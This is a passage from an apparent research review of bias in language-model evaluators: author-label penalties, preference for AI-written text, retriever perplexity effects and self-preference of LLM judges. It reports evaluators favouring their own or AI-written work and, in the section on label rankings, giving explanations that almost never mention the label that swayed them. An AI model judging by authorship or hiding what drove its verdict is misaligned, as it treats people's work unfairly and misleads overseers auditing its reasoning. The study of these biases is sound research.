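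| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer by a professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Answer by GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Labelling an answer as AI-written lowered its trust rating by a little over a tenth of a point. Being written by GPT-4o raised the rating by about twice as much, so when all the labels were true, people trusted the AI's answers more than the professionals' (3.78 against 3.67).

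All eight models rated an answer as more trustworthy when it was labelled as human-written, in most cases by a statistically significant margin. They also rated GPT-4o's answers as more trustworthy than the professionals'. This resembles the made-up evaluator that penalised the words "AI-authored" but favoured AI writing. The preference for GPT-4o's answers may not be a bias, however, because those answers may have been better. Sun and colleagues had experts check that the answers were comparable in length, format and relevance, but had no independent measure of their quality.

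To separate a penalty for the AI label from a bonus for the human label, Sun and colleagues also gave the models a placebo label, which listed the answer's source as the meaningless string "[TAG]". The models' ratings under the placebo were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, so most of the gap for health answers seems to be a penalty for AI.

They also measured attention weights, which determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to a model's next step, in several open-weight models. When the models gave their ratings, the label received more attention per token (a word or part of a word) than the answer did, and a human label received more than an AI label. These differences in attention can't explain the lower scores, because the placebo often received the most attention and did not lower trust in the same way.

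The other measurement was entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over several ratings. A model that puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on a 3 has an entropy of 0.33, and one that splits evenly between them has 0.69. AI labels raised the entropy, which Sun and colleagues interpret as greater uncertainty. But if a model was nearly certain of a 4, a label that shifts some of that probability to a 3 will also raise the entropy, so the increase may just reflect the drop in trust.

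The results in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) make the penalty look less like a fixed bias. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which included giving no source and attributing the statement to "a person", "an LLM" or a person of a particular nationality. This produced 192,000 ratings.

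Attributing text to an LLM lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. Attributing it to "a person" lowered agreement by slightly less, so some of the penalty came from naming any source. OpenAI's o3-mini instead agreed more when a source was named, by 0.67 points for a person and 0.60 for an LLM, a difference of only 0.07 points.

Nationality mattered far more. Attribution to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. In one case, its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have judged whether the statement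 suited its author rather than whether it was right. Something similar may happen in style exercises if an evaluator treats the author as part of what makes a Cockney monologue authentic.

### A ranking of labels

Language-model evaluators sometimes penalise an "unknown source" label more than an AI label. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all of them, so every "LLM" label was false. Swapping the human and LLM labels shifted choices towards the human label by 4 and 6 percentage points for the factual answers, and by 16 and 22 points for the stories. Swapping the "LLM" and "unknown source" labels shifted choices towards the LLM label by 4 or 5 points in all four comparisons.

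Marioriyad and colleagues combine this with a comparison involving an "expert" label to rank the labels in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The top position of "expert" is an inference, because they tested it only against "unknown" and only with GPT-4o. "LLM" and "unknown" differ by only 4 points, a net change of four verdicts in 100 pairs.

The ranking also doesn't behave like a single scale. For stories, Gemini's choices moved 22 points between the human and LLM labels and 5 points between LLM and unknown. On a single scale, they would have moved about 27 points between human and unknown, but they moved 6.

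If evaluators simply disliked machines, text labelled as coming from an unknown author should do better than text labelled as coming from an LLM. Sun and colleagues' placebo label did better than their AI label, and wording may explain why Marioriyad and colleagues' result differed. Marioriyad and colleagues told evaluators that the text "was generated by an unknown source". "Generated" suggests a machine, and "unknown source" sounds unreliable, whereas a string like "[TAG]" suggests neither. Researchers who want a neutral baseline are therefore better off using no label.

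*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, found that models favoured stories labelled as human-written over those labelled as LLM-written by between 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 45 points (Gemma 3 27B). It also tested labels unrelated to AI, some of which had larger effects. Qwen3 235B's choices between stories moved by 74 points towards an "educated" author, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points towards a story dated 2025 over one dated 1950. Gender labels moved choices by at most 6 points and ethnicity labels by at most 8, in no consistent direction.

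This contrast may arise because post-training has taught models to ignore an author's gender and ethnicity, while nothing has taught them to ignore the word "LLM". If so, post-training would partly reduce label effects rather than cause them. This is only a guess, and Germani and Spitale's results for Chinese authors show that any such training is incomplete.

The models almost never mentioned the human or LLM label when they explained their choices. In the 2025 experiments neither model ever did, and in the follow-up the rate was 2% or less for every model. An auditor who read only the explanations would conclude that the labels had no effect.

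### Citing documents instead of judging them

An author label can also affect how a model judges text when it hasn't been asked to evaluate it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question from documents that a search engine has found, and cites the ones it used. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) used questions for which only one of the retrieved documents contained the answer. They had Llama 3 rewrite the documents without changing the content, which gave them a human and an AI version of each. In each test, either the relevant document was human-written and the irrelevant ones were AI-written, or the reverse. The author labels were absent, true or swapped.

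They measured precision, the share of citations that pointed to the relevant document. These are the results for one of their two question sets when an AI had written the relevant document and people had written the others:

| Precision of citations | No labels | True labels (relevant document marked "LLM") | Reversed labels (relevant document marked "Human") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.6% | 42.1% | 52.7% |
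| Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 45.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 59.7% | 65.9% |

When a person had written the relevant document, labelling it as human-written again raised precision, by 6 to 15 points over labelling it as AI-written. Reversing the labels changed the share of correct answers by at most 3 points, so the models evidently still found the answer in the AI-labelled document but were less likely to credit that document.

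### Why the sizes differ so much

The effects range from a fraction of a point to 45 points, but much of that range comes from whether the evaluator scores texts or chooses between them. Suppose an evaluator would give two unlabelled stories 7.0 each, and a human label adds 0.1 to a story's score. In scoring, the label effect is 0.1. In pairwise choice, an evaluator with no randomness would pick the human-labelled story every time, so swapping the labels would produce a swing of 100 points. A small bias has the largest effect when the texts are evenly matched, and Haverals and Martin's texts were almost exactly matched in the blind condition. Their 34-point effect and the health study's effect of 0.1 of a mark could therefore come from biases of similar strength.

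| Study | Work judged | Evaluators | Advantage of a human label over an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin | Style exercises, in pairs | 13 models | 34 points |
| Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) | Short stories, in pairs | 2 models | 16 and 22 points |
| Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) | Factual answers, in pairs | 2 models | 4 and 6 points |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | Documents to cite | 3 models | 6 to 15 points of precision |
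| Sun and colleagues | Health answers, scored from 1 to 5 | 40 people | 0.13 of a mark |
| Germani and Spitale | Statements, scored from 0 to 100 | 4 models | Less than 1 point |

Marioriyad and colleagues used the same two models and the same pairwise format for stories and for factual answers, but the effect was about four times as large for stories, so format can't be the only thing that affects its size. Evaluators may rely more on the author's name when there is no correct answer to check, or the pairs of stories may have been more evenly matched than the pairs of answers.

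### Why these experiments can't test the effect of RLHF

Haverals and Martin suspect that RLHF contributes to the penalty, describing it as "effectively installing a learned reliability prior" in favour of human judgement. Sun and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that alignment with human preferences "may propagate human heuristic reliance into models". Germani and Spitale mention RLHF as one possible source of the nationality effects. Zhu and colleagues warn that raters who favour human-labelled text could pass this preference on through RLHF, though only if they see such labels.

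None of these experiments can test whether preference training affects the penalty, because they vary the label but not the training. Suppose a post-trained model scores stories one mark higher when they are labelled as human-written than when the same stories are labelled as AI-written. The effect of training depends on the base model's gap. If the base model shows the same gap, preference training added nothing. If it shows no gap, something in post-training created the bias, and researchers would still have to separate preference training from instruction tuning. If it shows a gap of two marks, post-training halved the bias.

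Comparing post-trained models doesn't help much to isolate the effect of preference training either. In Haverals and Martin's first study, Llama 4 Maverick had the smallest label effect and GPT-3.5 Turbo by far the largest, but these models differ in age, size and pretraining data as well as preference training. Marioriyad and colleagues leave the roles of pretraining data and fine-tuning to future work.

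Sun and colleagues do not provide the missing comparison, although they list Qwen3-30B in "base" and "instructed" variants. The model they link to as the base, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is itself post-trained. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, publishes the true base model separately, with "Base" in its name. Sun and colleagues also used the two variants only to measure attention and entropy, so even using a true base model would not have shown whether the drop in trust was there before post-training.

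## The preference for AI-written text when no author is named

Language-model evaluators usually judge a text less favorably when it is labeled as AI-written. But when no author is named, many of them choose AI-written text more often than people do. This preference is strongest for product descriptions and weak or absent for some other kinds of work. Models seem to share a preference for AI-written text, rather than each favoring its own writing.

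### Products, papers and films

The best-known evidence is *AI-AI Bias*, which Laurito, Davis and colleagues published in *PNAS* in July 2025. They collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plot summaries. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote their own versions. The same five then chose between the human version and an AI version of the same item, with no authors named. The task was to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy, and each pair was shown in both orders.

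The models wrote product descriptions from lists of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human-written descriptions, leaving out the sales prose. For abstracts, they were given the rest of the paper and a word limit. Without the limit, they wrote two to three times as much as the scientists. For films, they were given only the title and year, so the human and AI summaries could differ in content as well as style.

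| How often the AI text won | GPT-4's text, models choosing | GPT-4's text, people choosing | GPT-3.5's text, models choosing | GPT-3.5's text, people choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

GPT-4 may write clearer abstracts than scientists do, so Laurito and colleagues treat the share of human judges who prefer the AI-written text as the most that quality could explain. They count only a model's preference above that share as bias. For GPT-4's text, the difference is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for abstracts and 12 for films.

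The product result is the most convincing because people preferred the human descriptions, so any quality that people could see would have pushed the models toward those descriptions too. The 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias* allows that models might be "superhuman" shoppers that notice merits people miss, but considers a bias more likely. It calls its result for abstracts inconclusive, partly because an abstract is a sample of the paper's style and so gives some evidence about the paper.

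The human baseline is a weak measure of quality. It comes from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, who were not actual customers. They could also answer "no preference", and the preprint includes those answers in the total when it calculates the AI's share. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, 94 of 322 answers favoured the AI text, 185 favoured the human text and 42 favoured neither. The preprint reports the AI's share as 29%, but excluding the "no preference" answers raises it to 34%. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, excluding them raises the share from 46% to 53%.

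The models' shares exclude answers without a clear choice. If the published human shares still include such answers, as the unchanged 29% for products suggests, the human shares are a few points too low for a fair comparison. Correcting this would hardly change a 53-point gap, but it could remove much of the 11-point gap for GPT-3.5's abstracts.

In a letter to the same journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models were never told who wrote the texts, so they may have reacted to style rather than identity. Yu also suspected that amateurs wrote some of the human texts, and asked for a comparison with expert writing. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that professionals typically write product descriptions and abstracts, and that the human baseline was included to account for differences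 in quality.

They concede more on identity, accepting that the models may be responding to an "AI style" that makes whatever it describes seem better. They argue that this is still a mistake, because a product is no better for being described in that style. That seems right, and an origin effect doesn't require the evaluator to recognise an AI author.

### A shared taste

Each of the five models also chose among texts that included its own, so part of the preference could have been self-preference. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by rebuilding the results from 21,828 valid choices in the public records of the experiment. For each kind of text, they form a table with five writers down the side and five choosers across the top. The model for a cell in row i and column j is:

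share choosing the AI text = μ + a_i + b_j + γ × [i = j] + error

μ is the overall average, a_i is how attractive writer i's text is to all choosers, and b_j is how strongly chooser j leans towards AI text in general. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra share that a model gives to its own text. Each writer and each chooser has exactly one own-text cell. The other effects therefore cancel out, and γ is the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other 20.

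| | Average share for own text | Average share for other models' text | Own-model premium (γ) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. If models don't favor their own text, it shouldn't matter which chooser counts as the "own" model for each writer. There are 120 ways to assign the five choosers to the five writers, such as treating Llama as the writer of GPT-4's texts and Qwen as the writer of Llama's, and Żatuchin calculated γ for each. With the three kinds of text combined, 17 of the 120 assignments gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.14.

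The test did not detect an own-model premium. It had an 80% chance of detecting a pooled premium of 3.4 percentage points and a 97% chance of detecting one of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 points. Any own-model premium is small compared with the gap between the models and the people for GPT-4's product descriptions, which was 41 to 59 points, depending on the model.

Żatuchin compares whole cells because the choices within a cell are not independent enough to count as separate evidence. In three runs of the same cell, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, a far larger spread than chance would produce if the choices were independent. A more common analysis, which treats each choice as independent evidence, would have given a misleadingly strong result for self-preference (z = 3.9).

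Position bias, the tendency to choose a text because it comes first or second, partly explains why the cells are so unstable. In one cell GPT-3.5 chose the second text about 90% of the time, and in another Llama chose the first 92% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first text would score exactly 50%, regardless of the writing. Removing the items where position determined the choice changed individual cells by up to 42 percentage points.

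This could have hidden a self-preference if models relied on position more when judging their own text. Llama did for products, where position decided 72% of its choices about its own descriptions and 26% of the rest. As a result, it chose its own text 63% of the time, when it would otherwise have done so 83% of the time. Mixtral relied on position less when judging its own text. Across the four sets of texts with the records needed for a comparison (Llama's and Mixtral's product descriptions, and GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries), the average premium was −0.026 with the items that position decided and −0.025 without them. This shows no sign of a hidden premium, though four sets is a small sample.

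All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76% of the time. Their choices therefore depended heavily on which model wrote the description and very little on whether that model was also the judge.

The same test does show a large preference for model-written text (+0.148) in a different experiment from 2024, in which four models answered questions using a retrieved passage and a passage written by a model. But a passage that a model writes for itself usually contains the answer it would have given anyway, so the result can't show whether the model favors its own prose or just its own answer. Żatuchin has a business interest in the question because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, though anyone can recalculate the results from the public counts.

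### Newer models and other kinds of work

All five models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 stories by the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. People and one open-weight model rated the stories blind on 11 qualities. People rated the AI stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration, while the model rated them significantly higher for all 11 qualities.

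Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but "origin effect" is a better name because five different models wrote the stories. The size of the effect depends on the quality being rated. The model rated the AI stories 0.70 higher for novelty, while people rated them 0.15 higher, a difference of 0.55. For creativity, the two gaps were almost identical (0.10 and 0.11), and for elaboration, the people's gap was larger. The model's gap was larger for nine of the 11 qualities.

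These figures may understate the effect, because the model gave every AI story the maximum of 5 for creativity and the human stories averaged 4.90. The human and AI stories were also written from different prompts. The human ones came from forum users, so Yu's objection about amateur writing is stronger here than it was for the product descriptions.

Language-model reviewers also scored AI-written scientific papers higher in *LLM-REVal* (2025), where they accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. When two papers on the same topic were compared, the AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human-written paper in 26%. These rates don't show a bias without a measure of the papers' quality.

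*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) studies reviews that reviewers may have written with a language model's help. These reviews gave higher scores than purely human ones, by 0.25 points for human-written papers and 0.63 points for papers also written with a model's help. The 0.38-point difference could arise without favouritism towards AI text, because the model-assisted papers had lower scores to begin with and the model-assisted reviews gave more middling scores. For example, a reviewer who moved every score a fifth of the way towards 6 would add 0.2 to a paper that deserved a 5 and 0.6 to one that deserved a 3.

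At least one evaluator shows no preference. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) used 4,000 query-passage pairs, split equally among four levels of relevance. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the relevance of both versions. The rewrites got slightly more low ratings than the originals. When Balog and colleagues put rewritten passages into an ideal ranking of search results, the judge's score for the ranking went from 0.883 to 0.868 in one dataset and from 0.818 to 0.825 in the other. Neither change was statistically significant.

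This result comes from only one pair of models, but they belong to the same family, where a preference should have been easiest to find. The task may explain the difference, since a passage's prose has little to do with whether it answers a query, but a choice between two descriptions of the same product can depend entirely on the prose. The judge also scored passages one at a time, which makes a small bias harder to detect than in pairwise choice.

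Models also don't always prefer AI text when judging only style. In Haverals and Martin's blind condition and its later repetitions, models chose GPT-4's exercises about half the time, less often than people did. The human-written alternative was a professional translation of Queneau, which is much stronger competition than text from a shopping site.

### Perplexity in search engines and in evaluators

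Research on search engines suggests a possible mechanism for this preference. Several retrievers, which are models that score how well each document matches a query, rank AI rewrites above the human originals. AI text tends to have low perplexity, which means that a language model can predict its words more easily. At a perplexity of 20, predicting the next word is as uncertain as picking among 20 equally likely words. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that retrievers wrongly treat this predictability as a sign of relevance.

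In one study, Llama 2 rewrote documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Rewrites made at lower temperatures were more predictable and received higher relevance scores from the retriever ANCE. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets, although human annotators found little difference in quality between the rewrites.

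Small differences in meaning could have affected both perplexity and the score, so Wang and colleagues added a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts each document's perplexity only from whether an AI or a person wrote it. The second estimates how the retriever's score changes with that predicted perplexity. Lower perplexity went with a higher score in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and 10 of those results were statistically significant.

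This test is weaker than it sounds because it measures the effect of perplexity only if authorship influences the score in no other way. AI rewrites also differ from the originals in vocabulary, for example. There are only two kinds of author, so the predicted perplexity takes only two values, and the estimate is the gap in scores between AI and human text divided by the gap in perplexity. If AI rewrites have a perplexity 10 points lower and score 0.5 higher, the estimated effect is −0.05 per point of perplexity, whatever the reason for the higher scores.

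More direct measurements suggest that perplexity matters less. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared retrievers' scores with perplexity for about 57.6 million query-document pairs. The strongest correlation for any retriever was −0.033, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) measured perplexity with the retriever's own encoder, after reattaching a component that predicts words. The lower-perplexity version of a passage got the higher relevance score 42.2% of the time for one retriever on one dataset, and about half the time or less elsewhere. The reattached component was trained for the encoder before fine-tuning, so it may not accurately measure how predictable the text is to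 the fine-tuned retriever.

Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers learn the preference from their training data. Passages that people marked as relevant to a query had lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than other passages, and AI text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to reward these features will favour AI text even if it never saw any in training. Preference training could do the same to a reward model. Experiments that fine-tune retrievers on human or AI text also suggest that training affects the preference.

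The perplexity explanation is doubtful when applied to evaluators. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to an overlap between two training tasks, predicting hidden words and matching documents to queries. A chatbot that writes out a verdict was not trained on either task in that form. Tutone and colleagues found that their evaluator's scores fell as perplexity rose, for all 11 qualities. But AI stories tend to have lower perplexity and got higher scores, so the correlation may just reflect the preference it is supposed to explain.

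A model's own writing should also be the most predictable to that model, so if evaluators simply preferred text with low perplexity, they should clearly favor their own. Żatuchin found no such preference. This result doesn't rule out the perplexity explanation, because another model's text may be nearly as predictable to an evaluator as its own, and studies of self-preference provide more direct evidence on perplexity.

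### When the same evaluator also penalises the label

An evaluator can prefer unlabelled AI text and still penalise text labelled "AI-authored", as Sun and colleagues' eight models did. The two effects might combine according to the formula from the style exercises, in which true labels lower the log-odds of choosing the AI text by g, the value of a human label over an AI label, and reversed labels raise them by g. The table applies the value of g from Haverals and Martin's models, 0.72, to the models' choices of GPT-4's text. The table is only an illustration, because the label effect may be smaller for products and abstracts than for literary exercises.

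| Predicted share choosing GPT-4's text | Authors hidden (measured) | True labels | AI text labelled human, human text labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 80% | 94% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 63% | 88% |
| Films | 70% | 53% | 83% |

On these figures, if every text were truthfully labeled as human or AI, evaluators would choose human and AI film summaries almost equally often, but human sellers would still be at a large disadvantage. Hiding who wrote each text, the usual remedy for prejudice against a group, would help the AI text in every row.

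A person whose work is graded alongside AI work would be safest having a model rewrite it and not disclosing this. Someone who disclosed using a model would still benefit from its style, but the AI label would reduce that advantage. Someone who wrote unaided would benefit only from a human label, if the evaluator saw one. Laurito and colleagues warn that a preference for AI-written text would act as a "gate tax", requiring people to pay for access to a good model before an automated assistant would consider their work fairly.

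They also suggest that the models may be partly reacting to signs of an author's class, race or nationality, which human prose sometimes shows and AI prose usually lacks. In that case, the people least able to pay for writing help could lose the most. Yu asks whether to correct the evaluators or give everyone access to the same help. Wider access would reduce the unfairness between applicants but also encourage people to stop submitting their own prose.

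## Whether evaluators overrate or underrate their own unlabelled work

Żatuchin found almost no sign that the five models in the product experiment favoured their own text over other models' text. Many other studies report strong self-preference, but most of it disappears when researchers control for answer quality and the evaluator's ability. After these controls, some evaluators still overrate their own unlabelled work, some underrate it, and a few do both, depending on the task.

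### Two ways to misread a raw score

How often an evaluator picks its own answers depends on both its bias and the quality of those answers. Suppose a strong model and a weaker one answer 100 questions, with exactly one of them right on each, and the strong model is right on 80. If the strong model then judges every pair correctly, it picks its own answer 80% of the time.

A natural correction is to count only the 20 questions that the strong model got wrong. Suppose that, as evaluator, it picks its own wrong answer on nine of them, or 45%. This could be favouritism, but the model may also be guessing, since it couldn't solve these questions. To find out, a researcher can replace its wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer. If the model picks that answer on eight of the 20 questions, then 40 of the 45 percentage points don't depend on whose answer it was.

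### Comparing an evaluator with other models

Chen and colleagues correct for quality using the pooled verdicts of three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as "gold" judges. Human annotators agreed with the pooled verdict on 74 of the 100 pairs of answers they checked.

Correcting for the gold judges' preferences can show that a model that appears to favour its own work actually underrates it. On open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 52.3% of the time. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen underrated its own work by 2.2 percentage points. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so it overrated its own work by 4.5 points.

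The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, showed the largest bias. It overrated its own answers by 41.7 points when it judged them against Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's, while the 14B version overrated its own by only 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but a flaw in the measure could produce the same pattern. Poor judgement makes a weak model seem to overrate its answers and a strong model seem to underrate them. For example, an evaluator that picks at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. It seems to overrate its answers by 42 points if they deserve to win 8% of the time, and to underrate them by 30 points if they deserve to win 80% of the time.

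The flaw also weakens the comparison between base and post-trained models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own answers by 25.6 points, and the post-trained version by 0.2. Post-training may have removed a bias, or it may only have made the model a more competent evaluator.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training two models on the same data would reduce their bias. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations and had each model judge its own answers against the other's.

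| How far each model overrated its own answers | Before | After training on the same conversations | Developers' own post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5 points | 2.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1 points | 1.1 points | 7.6 points |

The paper labels the figures in its "before" column with the names of the post-trained versions, but the figures appear to belong to the base models. If so, Llama's bias was smaller and Qwen's was larger after the developers' post-training, which includes preference training. Two models are too few for a firm conclusion, especially as post-training changes the answers as well as the evaluator, but these results don't support the idea that post-training pushes self-preference in one direction.

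### Questions with checkable answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 11 models judged their own answers to mathematics, factual and coding questions against those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The paper then examined the pairs in which only one answer was right.

When Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, the choice was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Both results are possible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and picks its own answer on all 95, as well as on four of the five it gets wrong. It is then correct in 95 of the 99 cases where it picks its own answer, even though it does so on 80% of the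 questions it gets wrong.

When their own answers were wrong, stronger models tended to favour them more often. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem, and it was smaller still in models trained to reason at length.

A model that reached a wrong answer probably finds the argument for it convincing, and it might find the same argument just as convincing from another model. The 86% therefore does not show that the model favours its own work.

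### Substituting another model's wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests this with the substitution described above. It reran four earlier studies with 16 models on nine datasets, for 37,448 comparisons. Whenever the evaluator's own answer lost to a better one, the evaluator also judged other models' losing answers against the same winner. Self-preference is how much more likely the evaluator is to vote for its own losing answer than for another model's.

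About 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Only 51% of the results, each for one evaluator on one dataset, remained statistically significant. The table shows some of the most extreme results and two for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Evaluator | Task | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for other models' losing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
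| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended requests | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Factual questions | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |
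| GPT-3.5 Turbo | News summaries (CNN) | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 points |

On open-ended requests, the small model Qwen2.5 0.5B chose its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' losing answers 50.0% of the time. Random choice would produce similar rates, which suggests that the 41.7-point bias came from poor judging ability.

Of the 54 results, 20 were below zero. The analysis tested only for favouritism, so all 20 were classed as showing no bias. When the same p-values are used to test for the opposite bias, 13 of the 20 show an evaluator underrating its own work by a statistically significant amount. Three of the 13 effects are smaller than 2.5 points, but all four results for the GPT models' news summaries are near −20. Those four results come from the same two news datasets that earlier researchers used to argue that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favour their own summaries.

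The matching is imperfect, which matters most for summaries. Two summaries can both lose to a third while one is much worse than the other, so the GPT models may have been right to prefer the substitutes. For questions with definite answers, the researchers repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the evaluator, and the results were similar but less precise. They also found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the remaining bias only in some cases and often increased it for Qwen models.

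### Answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for both underrating and overrating, and found slightly more underrating. Twenty models answered 100 open-ended requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

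A model's self-preference is the share of these pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' answers. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly overrated their own work, nine underrated it and three did neither.

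Some of the negative results come from poor evaluators. Yang and colleagues also gave each model 100 pairs in which one answer was at least 2.5 points better. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking picked the better answer only 55% and 51% of the time. This is strange for such capable models, and the required one-letter reply may have lowered their scores. Leaving out every model that scored below 80% on this test removes two of the eight positive results and four of the nine negative ones. The five remaining negative results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Hunyuan-A13B (−15.2 points), Llama 3.3 70B (−15.1), Kimi-Dev-72B (−11.7) and Kimi-Linear-48B (−4.3).

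These models can tell good answers from bad, so their results deserve more weight. But the baseline removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. For every pair of other models' answers, the formula counts each answer once as the one to be chosen. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the evaluator gives the same verdict in both orders. Claude's baseline of 42.2% means it was consistent on about 84% of pairs. If it was equally consistent about its own answers, it preferred the rival's answer in both orders in about 65% of pairs and its own in 19%.

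The baseline corrects for inconsistency but not for taste. If Claude likes long answers as an evaluator but writes short ones, it will pass over its own answers because of their length rather than their authorship. GPT-5 and Gemini may also have overrated Claude's answers. When three experts grouped answers of similar quality, their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult cases. If the other 19 evaluators also passed over Claude's answers, the result would reflect those answers rather than Claude's view of its own work.

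### Human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the yardstick. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, and the same nine models rated them too. The researchers then fitted this equation:

evaluator's score = a + b × human score + γ × [own answer] + λ × [answer from a related model] + error

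Each term in square brackets equals 1 when the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The term a allows for an evaluator that is more lenient than people overall, and b allows for one that spreads its scores less widely. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate an answer at 0.5, the evaluator gives it 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 when the evaluator wrote it. The full equation also adjusts for differences between the six qualities.

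GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own work, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The biases were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same size as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

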